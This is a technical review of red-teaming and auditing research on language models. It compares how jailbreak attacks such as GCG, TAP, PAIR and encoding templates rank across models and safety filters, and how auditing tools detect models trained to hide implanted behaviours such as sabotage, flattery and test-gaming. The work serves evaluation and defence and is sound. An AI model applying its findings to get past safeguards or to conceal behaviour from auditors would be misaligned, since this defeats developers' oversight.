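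This is an easy test of rank transfer because the two targets come from the same family. The attackers also wrote their questions without feedback from the answers, so they could not adapt them to either target. The result agrees with HarmBench's high tau values within families, but it is no reason to expect the same order on another developer's model.

### Templates whose leaders changed

Rankings can differ even between models in the same series. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, tested whether jailbreaks could extract private details in a system prompt, such as phone numbers. One of their methods, Jailbroken, uses 29 templates. On Llama 2, the most successful were mainly a template that dictates the style of the answer and one that gives the model a role to play. On Llama 3, a template that discourages refusals did better. Wang and colleagues concluded that a universal template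 is hard to find and that attackers need to design templates for each model.

With 29 templates, a modest change in a few success rates can change which one ranks first. The full collection, Jailbroken, ranked more consistently. Among the 12 methods in the study's main comparison, it came first, joint first or second on five of the six models and fourth on Claude 3.5. It also had 29 ways to succeed on each request, which helps any method.

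Template attacks as a class have become less effective relative to other attacks since 2024, if two studies are comparable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, ran nine attacks on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that template attacks were the most effective, ahead of PAIR and TAP, among others. Franco found the opposite order on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

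The two studies measured success differently, though. Xu and colleagues counted the share of questions on which an attack succeeded, and one of their template attacks was a set of 77 templates. Franco tried six templates and counted every attempt separately. Fixed formats can also still work on newer models. The three formal formats in *Jailbreak Foundry* averaged a 65.2% success rate on GPT-5.1 without adapting to its responses.

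### What filters do to the order

Comparing two models can't show why attacks rank differently on them, because the models differ in many ways at once. Adding a filter to one model changes much less. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) added a filter to GPT-5.2 and tested the 30 *Jailbreak Foundry* attacks. The team ranked the attacks by their success on 50 requests, then tried them in that order on requests from another dataset, stopping on each one at the first success or after five attempts.

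Without a filter, the ranking carried over well to the new requests. The first attack on the list succeeded on 36% of them, compared with 5% for the first attack in a random order.

When the team added a safety classifier, which looks for harmful content, the top-ranked attack fell out of the top ten. The team also tested two other defences. One reconstructs the intent behind a prompt, and the other makes random changes to a prompt and checks whether the responses agree. The table compares the old ranking with a revised one. For the revised ranking, a language model ranked the attacks from their descriptions, and the team updated that ranking with results from earlier requests.

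| Defence on GPT-5.2 | One attempt, old order | One attempt, revised order | Five attempts, old order | Five attempts, revised order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 44.0% | 77% | 79.8% |
| Intent reconstruction | 12% | 39.0% | 62% | 67.0% |
| Random changes | 27% | 27.6% | 51% | 55.0% |
| Safety classifier | 3% | 14.0% | 19% | 34.6% |

When attacks are tried in the old order, the classifier appears to cut success within five attempts by 58 points, from 77% to 19%. With the revised order, the cut is 45 points, from 79.8% to 34.6%, which is a better estimate of the classifier's own effect. The difference of about 13 points comes from using an order that the classifier had made outdated. That difference may be an underestimate, because nobody knows the best possible order and the revised one was still being learned during the test.

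A developer who had only one attempt to test the intent reconstruction defence, and used last month's best attack, would think the defence far stronger than it is. With the old order of attacks, the defence seems to reduce the attack success rate from 36% to 12%. With the revised order, the rate falls only from 44% to 39%.

### Why the order changes

Like a filter, an instruction in the system prompt can change the ranking, though to a lesser extent. Wang and colleagues ran their 12 methods with an ordinary system prompt and again with one that told the model to follow a strict privacy policy. Tau between the two rankings is 0.74 on both Llama 3 and GPT-4o, higher than the 0.54 between Llama 2 and Llama 3 with the ordinary prompt.

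Although tau was fairly high, the best method with one prompt could still be a bad choice with another. On GPT-4o, Jailbroken was the best method with the ordinary prompt, scoring 100%. With the privacy policy, it scored 37.1%, while PIG, the team's own attack, scored 77.1%.

Training a model against a known attack may also change how attacks rank on it. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to refuse a pool of 180 GCG prompts, which they kept optimising against the model during training. They compared it with Zephyr, which has the same base model and similar training code. GCG ranked second of the 15 attacks on Zephyr and joint ninth on R2D2, while TAP rose from fourth to first. Tau between the two rankings is 0.09.

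The seven attacks that optimise the text of a prompt directly, including three versions of GCG, each succeeded between 60% and 70% of the time on Zephyr but no more than 5.5% of the time on R2D2. PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to write readable prompts, each had a success rate less than 11 percentage points lower on R2D2 than on Zephyr. Testing R2D2 with only the attack that worked best on Llama 2 would have given a success rate of 5.5%, although TAP succeeded 60.8% of the time.

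R2D2 also refused many more plain requests than Zephyr did, so its training made it more cautious in general as well as more resistant to GCG. General caution can't explain why TAP lost so little effectiveness. No comparable experiment exists for the commercial models in these studies, and the developers of those models rarely disclose which attacks they trained against.

Model capability is a plausible cause of the differences in ranking, but nobody has tested this properly. Some attacks put the request into a code that the model must decode, so a model that can't decode it is safe from them. In Wang and colleagues' study, one such attack, CodeChameleon, scored between 28.6% and 38.2% on Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, but 97.1% on GPT-4o and 82.9% on Claude 3.5. The four smaller models almost never refused prompts from Cipher, another such attack, yet they leaked the private details at most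 21.8% of the time, as we would expect if they could not follow the code.

Capability alone can't explain how well encoding attacks work. Cipher scored 74.3% on GPT-4o but only 5.7% on Claude 3.5, which refused most of its prompts. Encodings were also among the static templates that almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A more capable model may be easier to attack with an encoding until its developers train it to recognise the method. HarmBench's comparison of model sizes provides little evidence on this, because encoding attacks were not among its main methods.

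*Jailbreak Foundry* offers an explanation for the formal formats too. Commercial assistants have to handle code and structured documents reliably, which may leave them open to attacks in those formats, while OpenAI may have tuned GPT-OSS-120B to refuse them more readily. This is a guess, and the models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

Rankings can also change without any deliberate difference in training, as they did between Chang and colleagues' separate pretraining runs on the same data. Some of the reversals between commercial models may be due only to this kind of incidental variation between training runs.

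### Whether classes transfer better than single attacks

The leading attack changes from model to model, but the leading class of attack was more consistent in HarmBench. On 19 of its models, HarmBench tested both the seven text-optimisation attacks and a group made up of PAIR and two versions of TAP. The PAIR and TAP group had the higher average on 18 of the 19. The order was less consistent between the best-known members of the two classes. GCG, a text-optimisation attack, beat TAP on 14 models and lost on five.

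The order of the classes did transfer better, but it would have been a poor way to choose an attack. The text-optimisation class has a low average because it includes several weak attacks alongside GCG. On Llama 2 70B, the PAIR and TAP group averaged 14.7% and the text-optimisation class averaged 14.4%, but GCG scored 37.5%, about 21 points more than the 16.3% scored by the best attack in the PAIR and TAP group.

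The result also depends on which attacks are counted in each class. HarmBench includes two simpler attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues group them with PAIR and TAP when they review earlier work. With these two attacks included, the group leads on 12 of the 19 models instead of 18.

A low average success rate for a class of attacks can hide the one that works best against a well-defended model. GPT-OSS-120B resisted most of the attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, including most of those that disguise the request in the same general way as Mousetrap, but Mousetrap itself succeeded 82% of the time. A team that dropped the whole class because of its low average would have missed the model's worst weakness.

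Classes are more useful for predicting which attacks will fail together. All seven text-optimisation attacks failed on R2D2, and all three formal formats failed on GPT-OSS-120B. If a new model or filter defeats last year's best attack, the next one to try should therefore come from a different class.

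## Auditing tools and prompting strategies compared across models

In an alignment audit, an investigator has to find and describe unwanted behaviour that a model may have learned in training, such as flattering its users or favouring one country's interests. Unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, who knows what answer they want from the model, the investigator does not know what to look for, and the model may deny the behaviour when asked.

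Audits of ordinary models are hard to score because nobody has a full list of the models' hidden behaviours. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and test whether an investigator who has not been told about it can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare 13 tool configurations on 56 models.

### How AuditBench works

The main set of models consists of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others depend on the circumstances: one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company that published the benchmark, and behaves normally with everyone else.

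The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. Demonstration training used chat transcripts from another model acting out the behaviour. Document training used 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system that has the behaviour, and the model learned to act as described.

At this stage, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9%. The team then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method had them imitate conversations with any confessions edited out. The stronger method, which used KTO, also showed them the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining the two ways of implanting a behaviour with the two ways of suppressing confessions gives four groups of 14 models.

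The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one of these extra tools:

- *Prefilling* lets the agent write the opening words of the model's reply.
- *User sampling* has the model write the user's messages instead of its own.
- *Text completion* has the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format.
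- *Petri*, an automated auditor, supplies transcripts of test conversations it has already held with the model.
- *Scaffolded tools* are versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and the agent gets all the results at once.
- *White-box tools* read or alter the model's internal activity. Activation oracles are language models that describe this activity in words, sparse autoencoders break it into labelled features, and the logit lens translates it into likely next words. Two steering tools alter it to make the model more open, one by pushing it towards honesty and the other by imitating the effect of prefilling.

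The agent audited every model 16 times with each configuration, making 896 audits per configuration. It could end each audit with up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. Ten guesses is generous, so these success rates are better for comparing tools than for judging how often an audit would reach the right conclusion.

### Tool rankings in the four training groups

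With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits. Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion did best. Both succeeded in more than 50% of audits, and the better one succeeded in 58.0%. Activation oracles were the best white-box tool.

The leading tool's average depends heavily on one of the two document-trained groups, where it succeeded in 86.6% of audits. The four groups are the same size, so its average over the other three must be just under 50%. The table compares the extra tools with chat alone in each group.

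| How the behaviour was implanted | Training against confession | Effect of extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Scaffolded tools help a lot; activation oracles beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Documents | Stronger | Scaffolded tools still help; white-box tools help less |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Scaffolded tools help modestly; white-box tools help less |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Gains largely vanish, and many tools leave the agent worse off than chat alone |

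Chat therefore ranks higher in the last group. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that improved audits of the easier models often worsened audits of models in this group. A team that picked a tool based on results from document-trained models could make its audits less successful.

Some of the decline may come from how the team tuned the tools. They chose settings such as steering strength by testing them on 12 of the 56 models, all of which had the milder training against confession. Tools tuned on models with the stronger training might have worked better on those models.

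### Reversals between behaviours

The ranking of tools also changes with the behaviour. The agent had about the same overall success rate with Petri's transcripts as with chat alone, but the results differed on individual behaviours. The agent found a model's tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's transcripts and 17 of 64 with chat alone. Chat alone did better when the model cared so strongly about animal welfare that it withheld information, succeeding in 60 audits compared with 37 for Petri's transcripts.

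Across both behaviours, chat succeeded in 77 of 128 audits and Petri in 78, so their averages are nearly equal. Using the better configuration for each behaviour would have given 101 successes. On each behaviour, the gap between chat and Petri is far larger than chance would produce in 64 independent audits. However, the audits were not fully independent, because they covered only four models per behaviour and all 16 audits of a model used the same set of Petri transcripts.

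Petri does well on behaviours that take several exchanges to emerge, which probably explains its lead on deference. On animal welfare, the agent seems to have relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for itself. Most of Petri's scenarios were about sabotage, which none of the 14 behaviours closely matches.

White-box tools were inconsistent too. One model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. For the version with document training and the milder training against confession, the agent's results were:

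| Configuration | Successes in 16 audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
| Steering that imitates prefilling | 5 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 3 |
| Chat alone | 0 |

The sparse autoencoder's three successes against none in 16 audits could easily be chance, although Sheshadri and colleagues present the result as a case where the tool made the difference. The activation oracles' lead over chat is much too large to be chance. But on the model that favours Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, while scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of a document-trained version and all 16 of a demonstration-trained one. The team also used six behaviours when tuning the tools, including scepticism of regulation but not favouring Anthropic researchers.

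In a separate experiment, whether a tool helped also depended on the behaviour being audited. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, had an agent audit 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three planted medical biases. All three of their white-box tools helped the agent identify a bias towards giving Asian patients low doses. But when the bias was towards treating young patients aggressively, steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The agent had only 15 turns and each use of a tool took two, so an unhelpful tool also left fewer turns for questions.

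### The gap between a tool's evidence and an agent's success

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured this gap by also testing each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model tried to guess the behaviour from only the tool's output on fixed prompts. In another, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate.

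What an auditor needs to know is how much a tool adds to chat. For tool $T$, investigator $A$ and model $X$, that is

$$U(T, A, X) = P(A \text{ succeeds on } X \text{ with } T) - P(A \text{ succeeds on } X \text{ with chat alone}).$$

A standalone test leaves out $A$, so it can rank the tools differently from a test with an agent. The ranking can also change between investigators, even on the same model.

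Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, agents underuse good tools, typically trying user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Second, they follow false leads, because models steered towards honesty often report faults they do not have, which the agent then spends time investigating. Third, forming the right hypothesis is harder than recognising evidence for it. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

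How well a technique works depends heavily on how the agent uses it. Ordinary prefilling was no better than chat alone, but scaffolded prefilling was much better. The scaffolding writes good prompts for the agent and collects far more evidence, since each call returns 20 or 100 responses from the model instead of one. The comparison did not hold the number of responses equal, so some of the scaffolded tools' lead may come from the extra sampling, as it did for several jailbreak attacks.

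The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might get more out of noisy tools such as sparse autoencoders. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. If so, the scaffolded tools could lose some of their lead even if the audited models stay the same.

Audits in practice may also involve people. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent to examine five models. They identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their aims, which made them easier to catch than a model that does hide them. The test measured whether the whole audit succeeded, so it can't be used to rank tools for a human investigator.

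### A newer tool that leads on AuditBench

In April 2026, *Introspection Adapters* reported that its adapter beat all earlier black-box and white-box tools on AuditBench. The adapter is a small addition to a model's weights, trained so that the model describes behaviours it has learned. The comparison used AuditBench's standard agent, so the lead is not due to a different investigator.

The lead did not carry over reliably to other models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested introspection adapters on seven other hidden behaviours and found success rates from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model was trained. The researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses because they were proposing a rival method, but that motive does not easily explain a success rate of zero. Their method trains a new adapter for each model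 from that model's own training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Models that are easy to audit with one tool can be hard to audit with another. *WaXup* (2026), which trains models to report their own behaviours, used Qwen3-14B versions of the AuditBench models. For document-trained models with the stronger training against confession, it raised the share of correct self-reports by only 0.36 percentage points, a relative gain of 4.4%, which implies a starting rate of about 8%. *WaXup* describes this group as the hardest of the four, whereas AuditBench's agent had the most trouble with demonstration-trained models. The two studies used different base models as well as different methods, so either could explain the discrepancy.

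### Whether implanted behaviours resemble natural ones

All these rankings come from models in which researchers deliberately implanted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, notes that a tool that helps find implanted behaviours may not help find those that arise naturally.

Sheshadri and colleagues have good reasons for using implanted behaviours. The right answer is known, so anyone can score an audit. An AI agent can repeat the audit hundreds of times, whereas human investigators cannot audit a model again once they have learned its secret. Training the models not to confess brings the test closer to the case that worries auditors most, a model that actively hides its aims. Nobody knows which type of training best resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden aim, so the team recommends testing tools on many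 types.

They also accept that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model's internal activity in an easily readable way. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be spread across more of that activity. The models may also have faults that nobody implanted, and an agent gets no credit for reporting one.

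In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to train three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into two small language models, producing 61 models. Within each family of models with the same quirk, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often, but white-box tools could still detect it much more easily in some models than in others.

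More realistic training methods tended to produce quirks that were harder to detect. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models. That fell to 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another trained model's answers, and to 10.8% when the quirk was part of the base model's original preference training rather than added later. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the ranking of training methods by how easily their quirks were detected rarely stayed the same for another quirk or base model.

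These results rank training methods, so they do not show that the order of auditing tools would change on more realistic models. They do suggest that AuditBench may overstate how well white-box tools work. The best black-box tools beat white-box tools even on AuditBench, so they might also do so on more realistic models.

But narrow training may help the black-box tools as well. User sampling, in which the model writes a user's messages, exposed the bias towards Anthropic researchers because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training transcripts. Text completion was also most effective on models trained on documents, the kind of text the tool elicits. A behaviour that arose from a broad mixture of data might not appear in generated text this way, so the leading tools on AuditBench could lose their advantage too.

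Whether chat or a white-box tool works better can also depend on how truthfully a model explains itself. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow a hidden decision rule and to give faithful explanations, misleading ones or none at all. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When they were misleading or absent, some white-box tools helped. A ranking of methods from models that give faithful explanations is therefore a poor guide to auditing models that don't.

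Implanting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method and found that the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most general knowledge and chat ability. Among their own models, a related tool revealed more about those with the racial bias if they had kept more medical knowledge, but less about those with a gender bias if they had kept more chat ability. These are correlations, so the damage may not be the cause.

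AuditBench initially had a more obvious defect. An error in the data for the stronger training against confession caused some models to continue their replies with an invented message from the user. This happened in about 20% of the audit transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues sampled, almost all from models with that training. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had not, the error could have distorted the comparison between training groups.

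### Ten ways to ask a question

Auditors also need to know what a model can do, and a poor prompt can make it look less capable than it is. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten prompting strategies on multiple-choice biology questions. One asks only for the answer. Others ask the model to reason at length, rate its confidence, criticise its first answer or eliminate the wrong options.

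Ten strategies were each tested on 840 combinations of six model configurations, five benchmarks and 28 jailbreak attacks. No strategy came close to being best everywhere. The share of combinations in which a strategy was best ranged from 3.0% to 20.2%. If all ten were equally good, each would be best about 10% of the time by chance, so there are some real differences between them.

The prompting strategy that won most often changed with the model's capability. Simply asking for the answer won most often on the two weakest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (26% of the time) and Sonnet 4 (20%). Having the model restate the question in plain form before answering won most often on Opus 4.5 (26%) and on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking (34%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that weaker models cannot make use of the extra instructions. Most of the 28 attacks disguise the question, which favours restating it,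 so this strategy may have less of an advantage on ordinary questions.

The winning strategy also varied when the team asked the questions without any attack. Eight of the ten strategies won at least one of these 30 combinations of model configuration and benchmark. Asking for long and careful reasoning won most often, in eight of them. Many of these wins may be luck, because some benchmarks are small. On CloningScenarios, for instance, the scores are all multiples of 1/33, so a single question can change a strategy's score by three percentage points.

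The number of points lost by choosing a poor strategy varied much more clearly. Without an attack, simply asking for the answer scored an average of 24.7 points below the best strategy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that need a lot of reasoning, but only 1.1 points below on a benchmark that mainly tests recall of biology. A team that chose this strategy based on the recall benchmark would have badly underestimated the same models on GPQA Diamond.

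Several strategies were often close to the best, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that using only one would understate a model's ability by several points under most of the attacks, so they report the highest of the ten scores. Taking the highest of ten noisy scores also favors lucky results, so some of those points may be due to chance. Choosing the strategy on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would remove that bias.

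## Choosing methods for an evaluation suite

A lab about to release a model, or a public institute that has agreed to test one, must choose its testing methods before anyone knows which will work on that model. The budget is usually fixed, so each extra method leaves less for the others. There are four main ways to spend it.

| Policy | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run last year's winner | One method's run, with nothing spent on choosing | The winner does badly on the new model |
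| Run a fixed portfolio, a set of methods that find different failures | A run of every method on every model | Each method gets a small share of the budget, or one new defence stops them all |
| Run a short pilot of many methods on the new model, then spend the rest on the best | The runs of the methods that the team drops | A pilot that is too small or too short leads the team to drop the wrong methods |
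| Build a method for the new model | Expert time, or computing for training | The builders overlook a type of failure, and nobody can compare the results with last year's |

HarmBench's results show that running two attacks can be much more reliable than running one. GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, TAP, PAIR and PAP each fall at least 23 points short of the best attack on at least one of four models (Llama 2, Vicuna, Zephyr and R2D2). Running both GCG and TAP takes more compute, but a team that did so would never fall more than 5.5 points short on these models. AutoAttack combines four attacks on image classifiers for the same reason.

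### A pilot on the new model

Suppose a team tries each of two methods on 25 requests. If their true success rates are 50% and 30%, the better method will come out ahead about 93% of the time. If the true rates are 35% and 30%, it will do so only about 65% of the time, but choosing the wrong method then lowers the success rate by just five points. The average loss is under two points in both cases. A small pilot therefore prevents most large mistakes, even though it can't reliably separate methods with similar success rates. The average loss grows when more methods are compared, because there are more chances for a weak one to score best by luck.

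The same luck inflates the winner's score in the pilot, so the team should report success rates from requests that weren't used in the pilot. It should also allow as many attempts per request in the pilot as in the main test. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N after five calls per request but had lost that lead by 100 calls, so a five-call pilot would have favoured TAP.

Pilots are least useful on the most robust systems. A method that succeeds on 2% of requests has about a 60% chance of failing on all 25 requests in a pilot. If every method scores zero, the team has spent part of its budget and still has no reason to prefer one.

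Public institutes also advise starting small. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends running a small sample of test cases to expose problems before scaling up. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar French advice to first identify the decision the results will inform, then use light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Neither paper discusses how to choose between attacks, but using a pilot to make that choice applies the same idea.

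### Choosing a portfolio by new failures

The highest-scoring methods may not make the best suite, because they may find the same failures. Here are invented results for four methods on 100 requests to last year's model.

| Method | Requests broken | New after P | New after P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | – | – |
| Near-copy of P | 38 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 25 | 15 | – |
| R | 14 | 10 | 8 |

A team that ran the two highest scorers would break 42 requests. P and Q together break 55, even though Q scores 13 points less than the near-copy. A team that ran three methods would break 56 requests with the top three scorers and 63 with P, Q and R.

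Greedy selection builds a portfolio this way. Let $B_m$ be the set of requests that method $m$ breaks, and let $F(S)$ be the number that at least one method in the portfolio $S$ breaks:

$$F(S) = \Big|\bigcup_{m \in S} B_m\Big|.$$

Start with an empty portfolio and keep adding the method that increases $F$ the most.

This is not always the best portfolio, but it can't be far off. Let $\text{OPT}$ be the most requests that any $k$ methods can break together, and suppose the greedy portfolio has broken $F_t$ so far. Adding all $k$ of the best methods would bring the total to at least $\text{OPT}$, so at least one of them must add $(\text{OPT} - F_t)/k$ or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much as that one. Each step therefore removes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps

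$$\text{OPT} - F_k \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k \text{OPT} \le \frac{1}{e}\,\text{OPT}.$$

The greedy portfolio therefore breaks at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as many requests as the best portfolio of the same size. For two methods the minimum is 75%. Greedy selection can miss the best pair. Suppose two methods break 30 requests each, with none in common, and a third breaks 16 from each group. Greedy selection takes the third method first because it breaks 32, then adds one of the others for a total of 46, while the first two together would have broken 60.

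This loss is avoidable when there are few candidates. A computer can check all 142,506 ways of choosing five attacks from 30 almost instantly. Either way, the resulting choice can be poor if the assumptions behind $F$ are wrong.

The greedy guarantee assumes that every method uses the same amount of the budget. When the amounts differ, the natural adjustment of picking the method that finds the most new failures per unit of budget can do badly. With a budget of 100 units, this rule would pick a method that uses 1 unit and finds 2 failures over one that uses 100 units and finds 100 failures, leaving too little budget for the second.

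The calculation also assumes that adding a method never makes the others less effective. This is true if the methods run separately, but may not be in an alignment audit, where one agent has limited time to use all the tools. In AuditBench, the agent was less successful with some tools than with chat alone.

A bad judge may do the most damage. If the judge counts one method's useless responses as successes, those false successes will probably fall on different requests from the other methods' real ones. The method then seems to add a lot, so greedy selection picks it early. With keyword matching as the judge, the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested could easily be added to a portfolio this way.

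Finally, the guarantee applies only to the systems and requests used to collect the data, so a portfolio that achieves 63% of the possible breaks on last year's model may achieve none on this year's.

### Leaving out whole systems

A team can estimate how a portfolio will do on a new system by using leave-one-system-out validation. The team removes every result for one system, chooses methods using the remaining results, and measures selection regret on the removed system. It repeats this for every system.

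The next table does this for the same six attacks and four models, using the success rates that Mazeika and colleagues published. Each choice has the highest average on the other three models. Success rates don't show how much two attacks overlap, so a pair's score on each model is the score of its better attack. Running both attacks would succeed on at least that many requests.

| Model left out | Single attack chosen | Regret, points | Pair chosen | Regret, points |
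|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | TAP | 23.2 | AutoDAN and TAP | 23.2 |
| Vicuna | TAP | 15.0 | GCG and TAP | 0.5 |
| Zephyr | TAP | 8.5 | GCG and TAP | 5.5 |
| R2D2 | GCG | 55.3 | GCG and AutoDAN | 43.8 |
| Average | | 25.5 | | 18.3 |

When the choice is based on results from all four models, GCG and TAP are the best pair, with an average regret of 1.5 points. When one model is left out of the choice, the average rises to 18.3 points. The pair still does better than a single attack, but much of its apparent reliability came from choosing it with all the results already known.

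Holding out requests instead of models would have hidden the problem. A team that chose a pair of methods using half of the 400 requests and tested it on the other half would almost certainly have chosen GCG and TAP again and found a regret close to 1.5 points. That test shows only that the choice doesn't depend on which requests the team used.

A team checking its choice of methods on left-out systems should leave out closely related systems together. Attacks rank in similar orders on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, so a team that leaves out one and keeps the other will overestimate how well its choice carries over to new systems. But a shared base model doesn't guarantee that results on one system will predict results on another. R2D2 produced the largest regret when it was left out, even though Zephyr, which has the same base model, stayed in the data, because R2D2 had been trained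 against GCG. A team that expects such training can run a stricter test by choosing methods using only systems released before some date and testing the choice on later ones.

Four models are far too few to give a reliable average, and one of them accounts for more than half of the regret in both columns. They do show that the danger comes from a system whose defences differ from those of all the earlier ones.

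### A fixed suite and an adapted one

A lab comparing the safety of a new release with the last one needs to test both with the same methods, judge and budget. If any of these changes, the attack success rate may fall only because the attacks got worse. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 had this problem, because the model that wrote the attacks changed along with the target.

A lab that wants to find the worst failures before attackers do needs the opposite. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Attack Atlas* that ready-made attack sets often suit particular models and can create a false sense of security about others. Developers can also train on a suite they know, which lowers its scores faster than it lowers the risk.

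According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of public AI institutes, evaluators should always score responses in the same way, but whether they should also fix the prompts and settings depends on their purpose. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. The guidance covers capability measurement and excludes red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the same reasoning applies there. An adapted suite can change its attacks for each model, but if it also changes its judge, its results can't be interpreted.

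Running both a fixed suite and attacks adapted to each release shows how well a new release resists known attacks and how well it resists an attacker who adapts. Suppose the fixed suite breaks the old release on 20% of requests and the new one on 5%, while adapted attacks with equal budgets break them on 35% and 33%. The new release resists the known attacks much better, but is only slightly harder for a persistent attacker to break. Reporting only one pair of results would mislead some readers.

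Running the newly adapted attacks on the old release also helps. If they succeed on 60% of requests there, the new release is stronger and the attackers have improved too. The lab can then add the best of these attacks to next year's fixed suite, provided it runs the old and new versions of the suite side by side once so that scores stay comparable from year to year.

### When an imperfect suite still ranks systems well

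A fixed suite can put models in roughly the right order without including the best attack on each one. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking Agent Backbones* with b3, a benchmark for the language models inside AI agents. Many of its attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker inserts into text the model reads, such as a web page or a document.

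The researchers built ten imaginary applications, each with three levels of defence, and turned them into an online game. The 947 people they recruited made 194,331 different attacks on seven models, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers ran the successful attacks again on all seven models, kept the 210 with the highest average scores (seven for each application and level), and used them to rank 34 models.

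Most changes to the selection made little difference to that ranking. The team tried using three times as many attacks, taking an equal number from each of the seven models, and scoring each application by its most effective attack alone. Leaving out an attack's results on the model its author had been targeting didn't change the ranking at all.

Two other changes affected the ranking more. Bazinska and colleagues created ten new applications and had a language model rewrite the attacks to fit them. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the original. The language model then rewrote those attacks back to fit the original applications, which left them weaker than the attacks people had written, and the correlation was 0.57. The team concludes that the quality of the attacks matters more than the choice of applications.

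These two figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is plausible. The team reports that about 97% of random rankings would have a correlation below 0.75 and about 90% below 0.57. Those percentages fit a comparison of about seven models, not 34, and with seven models the two correlations are hard to tell apart. The models' order also changed with the type of task, for instance between attacks meant to change an agent's message and attacks meant to make it misuse a tool.

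A suite that needs far less computing can sometimes rank models in nearly the same order as a larger one. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 33 small open models with six methods, which together produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They also sent each model each plain request once. Across six model families, the rank correlations between the two sets of success rates were 0.94 (Spearman) and 0.83 (Kendall's tau). The six attacks took about 29 minutes per request on one high-end chip, and the plain request took a second.

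Plain requests predict how models will rank but not how often attacks will succeed. They usually worked less than 5% of the time, except on models that the six attacks could almost always break. Using too few requests can also hide differences between models. A model that answers 1% of plain requests has about a 60% chance of answering none of 50, which would tie it with a model that never answers any. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models better than their other quick tests only with 50 or more requests, and they expect this number to rise as models become more robust.

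These rankings work when the models differ so much in general robustness that how well each attack suits each model can't outweigh the difference. Agreement is likely to be lower when a lab compares two of its own recent releases, which may be nearly equal in robustness.

Training against part of the suite can also reverse the order. With only GCG in the suite, R2D2 would appear more robust than Llama 2, but Llama 2 is well ahead under TAP and the plain request. Training heavily on plain requests could make the plain-request test misleading in the same way.

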